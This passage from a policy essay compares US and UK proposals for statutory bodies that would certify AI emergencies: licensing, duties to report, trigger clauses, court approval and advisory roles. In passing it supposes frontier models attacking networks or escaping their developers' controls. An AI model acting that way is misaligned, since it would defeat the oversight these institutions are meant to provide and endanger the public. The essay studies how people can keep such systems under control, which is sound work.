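
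The draft would also let the center advise the President, recommend action based on audits, and refer cases to the Attorney General. Its provisions on the center do not provide for an emergency finding.

| | H.R. 9363 | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory access for the center | No | No | Incident reports and audit results, but no general right to test models |
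| Protection for the director | None | None | None |
| Emergency finding | No | None in the provisions on the center | None in the provisions on the center |
| Annual funding for the center | $20 million | None in the provisions on the center | $100 million, plus fees |
| Expiry | 5 years | None in the provisions on the center | 3 years |
| Progress by December 2026 | Committee approval in June | Not law | Not law; still a draft in July |

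Transformer judged in July that the draft's clause overriding state AI laws had left it almost no chance of passing in the present Congress, although its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. Gupta expects the debate to resume when a new Congress convenes in January (*Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Bills that have not passed by then lapse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress might do little until something frightening happened and then rush to strengthen the center. That forecast is plausible, but a certifier created after the first emergency would come too late to certify it.

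### Britain's promises and its cyber bill

In July 2024, soon after taking office, the Labour government promised legislation to "place requirements" on developers of the most powerful models (TechRadar, *New UK Government unveils bills for AI, Cybersecurity and Resilience*). The promise was in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme. A year later a minister declined to commit to statutory powers for AISI. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

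The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI emergencies*. This is slightly too strong, because ministers can make sweeping emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. But they can do so only when an emergency has begun or is about to begin, and before then they have few powers to use against an AI developer.

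On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* to consider how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to explore whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect essential services from loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

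Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also feared that incident reporting might apply only to victims, such as hospitals and water companies, and not to the companies that built the AI.

A week later the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) reports that secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to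 gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, with near misses reported voluntarily, if at all.

The two descriptions are compatible if the power is broad but available only after an incident. Polo's criticism would then be partly out of date, since there would be a new power, but it would not cover the Friday model, which has not yet harmed anyone. Miller also reports that when MPs debated the clause in late November, the minister could not immediately give an example of what it would cover. Under either description, AISI would not get a power of its own. The bill had already run out of time in one parliamentary session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), and was still not law at the start of December.

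### Five ways to design a finding

Either legislature could go further, and the table rates five of the possible designs against the tests of access, measurement, independence and effect.

| Design | Access | Measurement | Independence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory certifier | Compulsory, at least within the country | Better only if money and staff come too | Depends on who appoints and pays | Formal finding, which ministers can still ignore |
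| Duty to report and answer | Unchanged | Unchanged, but open to criticism | Harder to bury a finding | Ministers must explain themselves |
| Trigger clause | Developers have more reason to resist | Errors cost more | Stronger pressure on testers | Automatic |
| Agreement of a second body | Both bodies need it | Fewer false alarms, more missed emergencies | Harder to invent a finding, easier to block one | Slower, but more convincing |
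| Advice only | Depends on goodwill | Room for uncertainty | Ministers control publication | Depends on persuasion |

### A statutory certifier

The most ambitious British proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* by the campaign group ControlAI, would turn AISI into an independent regulator. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Great American AI Act draft, and would have to submit shutdown procedures when they applied. An AI Security Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

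The best argument for this design is that AISI would learn about a dangerous model early. A developer that needed a licence could not keep a model inside the company for months before deciding whether to mention it. The law could also give AISI's director a fixed term, give the institute its own budget, and require published conditions for a finding. In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that any AI bill should settle who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). ControlAI offers an answer to that question.

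An American company training a model in California would not need a British licence unless it wanted to do business in Britain. ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities would also be disputed immediately, because it includes AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A regulator that had to treat the industry's normal practice as a violation would find it hard to distinguish a real emergency.

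A narrower law could leave out licensing. It could require developers operating in Britain to give AISI their most capable models, including those deployed internally, and let AISI certify an emergency against published conditions. Ministers would keep all the powers to act. This would improve AISI's access and independence without making it a general regulator, but its tests would be no better at showing whether harm was three days or three months away.

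### A duty to report and a duty to answer

Parliament could instead require AISI to report any finding of serious danger to the responsible minister and a parliamentary committee at the same time. The minister would have to publish a reply within a fixed period, perhaps seven days, saying what the government would do or why it would do nothing.

Britain already does something similar for climate change. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament each year on progress in cutting emissions. The government has to respond, but it can reject the committee's advice and often does less than the committee recommends.

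This design would help most when a minister wanted to keep a warning quiet. The directors' November letter reached the public because Burnham chose to publish it. If ministers had had a duty to answer, MPs would have known about the letter even if he had wanted to keep it private. AISI would need no power over developers, so companies would have little new reason to withhold models from it.

Some findings would be too dangerous to publish in full. A committee of MPs and peers that already handles secret intelligence could receive the details, while the public received a short statement that AISI had made a finding, with the deadline for the minister's reply. The reply could still be evasive, so a duty to answer mainly helps people who are prepared to read the answer and object to it.

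H.R. 9363 includes a similar but much slower process. The Commerce Secretary, rather than the testers, would report to Congress each year on new AI capabilities that might affect national security, and nobody would have to reply.

### Automatic consequences

Of the five designs, only a trigger clause would work if everyone in charge was unavailable or reluctant to act. The company would have to act as soon as the testers signed a finding. American drought payments already work on this principle.

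The cost of an error depends on what the clause triggers. Suppose an emergency would do $3 billion of damage and prompt action would avert all of it. The developer pays the cost of acting whether or not the emergency is real, so acting is worthwhile on average when the chance of an emergency is above that cost divided by the damage. For a three-day freeze on the model that costs $20 million, the threshold is

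20 / 3,000, or about 0.7 per cent.

If the clause made the developer withdraw the model for good, at a cost of $2 billion, the threshold would be

2 / 3, or about 67 per cent.

The figures are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds would be large under most realistic assumptions. An alarm that is right a quarter of the time, as in the earlier example of an institute with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, easily justifies the freeze but falls far short of justifying withdrawal. A sensible trigger clause would therefore authorise only a freeze of a few days and leave longer measures to a minister or a court, who would have to use that time well for the freeze to achieve anything.

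The 30 November proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from the same concern about time. He wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei compares it to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, as Gupta reports. He would also let the government block training or deployment when capabilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety, and have either state agencies or licensed private testers carry out compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

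The waiting period is useful because it would start without anyone having to find an emergency. It would apply to every model that advanced the frontier, giving testers two or three months to examine each one before it could speed up research on its successor. Testers would need a finding only to extend the wait. If they were unsure, the wait would still protect the public for at least the first 60 days.

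A 60-day wait would have kept the Friday model, which the company had already used for some weeks to write code and run experiments, out of any work on its successor during that time. The wait that Anthropic is trying for itself lasts only 14 days and exempts safety research, so the model would already be in use under that rule.

But the proposal covers only one route to an emergency. A model waiting to join the research programme could still attack a network or escape its developer's controls. The reported outline also does not name the qualified agency. If it is CAISI, the White House could influence the decision to extend.

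The rules would burden companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he would pair the rules with tighter controls on exports to China, partly to give American companies more room to slow down. Representative Greg Casar instead wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to do so.

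### Agreement from a second body

Anthropic has also drafted a bill under which experts' findings could lead to a shutdown only if a court agreed. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that evaluators under the Commerce Department would decide whether a model posed an imminent risk of serious harm to at least 50 people or $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Federal judges in Washington could then halt the model.

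This is the American proposal closest to certification as defined here. The conditions are set in advance, experts apply them, and someone else decides what to do. Judges can grant temporary orders within hours, and a president can't fire them for their rulings. They would also make the evaluators explain their evidence under hostile questioning, which ought to discourage careless findings.

Only the Commerce Department could bring a case. If the Secretary declined, the evaluators' finding would never reach a judge. A better version would let the evaluators go to court themselves, or at least require the Secretary to publish any refusal. The threshold is also high for a danger that may be hard to measure. Testers who were sure that a model could break into hospitals might still be unable to show that 50 people were at imminent risk.

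The second body could also be a panel of outside experts. Truthout notes that developers might pay the evaluators' salaries under Anthropic's draft. To avoid this problem, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that companies pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. The plan is for routine audits, but the clearinghouse could also keep a list of experts ready to review an emergency finding, so that a developer would have no say in who reviewed its model.

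A foreign institute would be the most persuasive second signatory. If AISI and CAISSI both concluded that an American model was dangerous, few people could dismiss the finding as British overcaution or White House politics. H.R. 9363 would help a little by letting the center share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except those in countries such as China.

But requiring both institutes to agree would give each government a veto. The White House has reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers, who couldn't sign anything without access to the model. Requiring two signatures would reduce false alarms, but the institutes would miss more real emergencies. The rule would work better if either institute could publish its own view when the other refused to sign or did not reply within a few days.

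### Leaving the decision to elected leaders

Many people would rather keep AISI and CAISSI as advisers. Burnham said on 30 November that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to 10 Downing Street. The Commons business committee would also let ministers decide how much risk is acceptable, though it wants a separate regulator to enforce their decisions.

Advice suits the present evidence because that evidence supports rough probabilities better than a yes-or-no answer. If AISI had needed to meet published conditions before writing to Burnham in November, its directors might well have waited, because they did not know when recursive self-improvement would arrive.

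The weakness is that good advice may have no effect. Ministers who are free to decide can also delay, and voters cannot judge how well they used that freedom if the warning was private. Requiring ministers to answer the advice would remove much of this weakness and still leave the decision to them.

### Would companies stop cooperating?

A company may be less open with a tester that can shut it down. Its engineers now help testers understand a model because the testers may find a flaw worth fixing. If those conversations could lead to a licence hearing, the company would send a lawyer instead of engineers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that geopolitics and developers' superior knowledge already complicate enforcement. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation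 grow.

This is a serious worry, but voluntary access also has problems. AISI had no power over Anthropic and still lost access to Mythos 5.1. Companies also cooperate with regulators when they have to. In June, Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that Amodei himself wants compulsory AI tests modelled on those in aviation, with the power to block or reverse a release.

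Aviation also offers a way to protect candour. American pilots can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate or punish them, while the Federal Aviation Administration keeps the power to ground aircraft. An AI law could separate the jobs in the same way. AISI would test and report, and a regulator would demand models and impose penalties. The separation cannot be complete, though, because no company would expect AISI to keep quiet about a model that was about to cause a disaster.

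H.R. 9363 goes too far in protecting companies. A better clause would stop governments from using shared information for ordinary regulation but make an exception for imminent danger.

### Can a statute protect the testers?

Creating an institute by law doesn't guarantee it adequate funding or good leadership. Under H.R. 9363, the administration could leave the center with $10 million and a compliant director without breaking the law. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made independent federal agencies harder to sustain. It cites *Slaughter*, a case about the President's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress may therefore be unable to give a certifier's director much protection from dismissal.

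Transformer makes a more hopeful argument, that a statute would at least protect the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Abolition is probably easier to prevent than political influence, because a president would need Congress to close a statutory center but could weaken it through appointments and budgets.

Parliament has more freedom to protect a British certifier. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official economic forecasts, and the Chancellor needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The office has no power over tax or spending, but when the government announced large tax cuts without one of its forecasts in September 2022, investors treated the omission as a warning sign. Parliament could give AISI's director similar protection. Ministers could still cut AISI's budget, but MPs who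 had a say in the director's appointment would be more likely to notice.

### Who would hold the keys?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei's essay discussed aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. He called the regulator the plan's single point of failure and predicted that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Experts can be wrong, ambitious or too close to the industry they came from. Voters cannot remove them, which makes them especially unsuited to hold emergency powers.

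The objection is strongest against ControlAI's board, which could both set the rules and order a shutdown. It is much weaker against a finding that leaves the declaration to ministers or the shutdown to a judge. Even a trigger clause can be modest if its effects last only three days.

An expert finding can also restrain politicians. A legislature could bar the government from shutting down an AI model until an expert body has made a finding. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have needed its own testers to sign off on the evidence before it restricted Anthropic's two models in June 2026. The rule would need an exception for harm already under way, so that the government could act immediately if, for example, a hospital's systems were failing. The experts could block a shutdown but not order one, which should worry Le Pogam less than a kill switch.

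### What needs no new law

Amodei pointed out in June that AI can change enormously in the years Congress may take to act. In the meantime, both governments could take several useful steps by ministerial decision.

AISI could publish which test results would lead it to warn ministers, such as a model taking over a defended network in a stated share of attempts, with safeguards on and off. It is already drafting international standards for the G20 meeting in mid-December and could add these thresholds to them. The American center could do the same if the Commerce Secretary agreed. The thresholds would need frequent revision as models improved. AISI should publish the old version beside the new one each time, so that people could see whether it had raised a threshold just as a model was about to cross it.

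Ministers could also adopt a publication rule. Burnham could write to AISI's directors saying that the institute will publish a summary of every major evaluation within 30 days, and that if a minister withholds one, AISI will say so without giving details. A later prime minister could cancel the rule, but would have to do so openly or risk somebody noticing the first missing summary. The Commerce Department could adopt the same rule and end the current uncertainty about what its testers may say.

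The most urgent step may be to rehearse the handover from testers to crisis managers. The Cabinet Office said in October that it was working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the incidents governments normally plan for. A useful exercise would begin late on a Friday with an ambiguous test result about an unreleased American model. AISI's duty officer would have to find out who in the Cabinet Office takes the call, who wakes the Prime Minister, and who has the mobile number of someone at the company with the authority to switch the model off. The company and CAISSI should take part, because British officials could do everything right and still be unable to reach anyone at the company in California.
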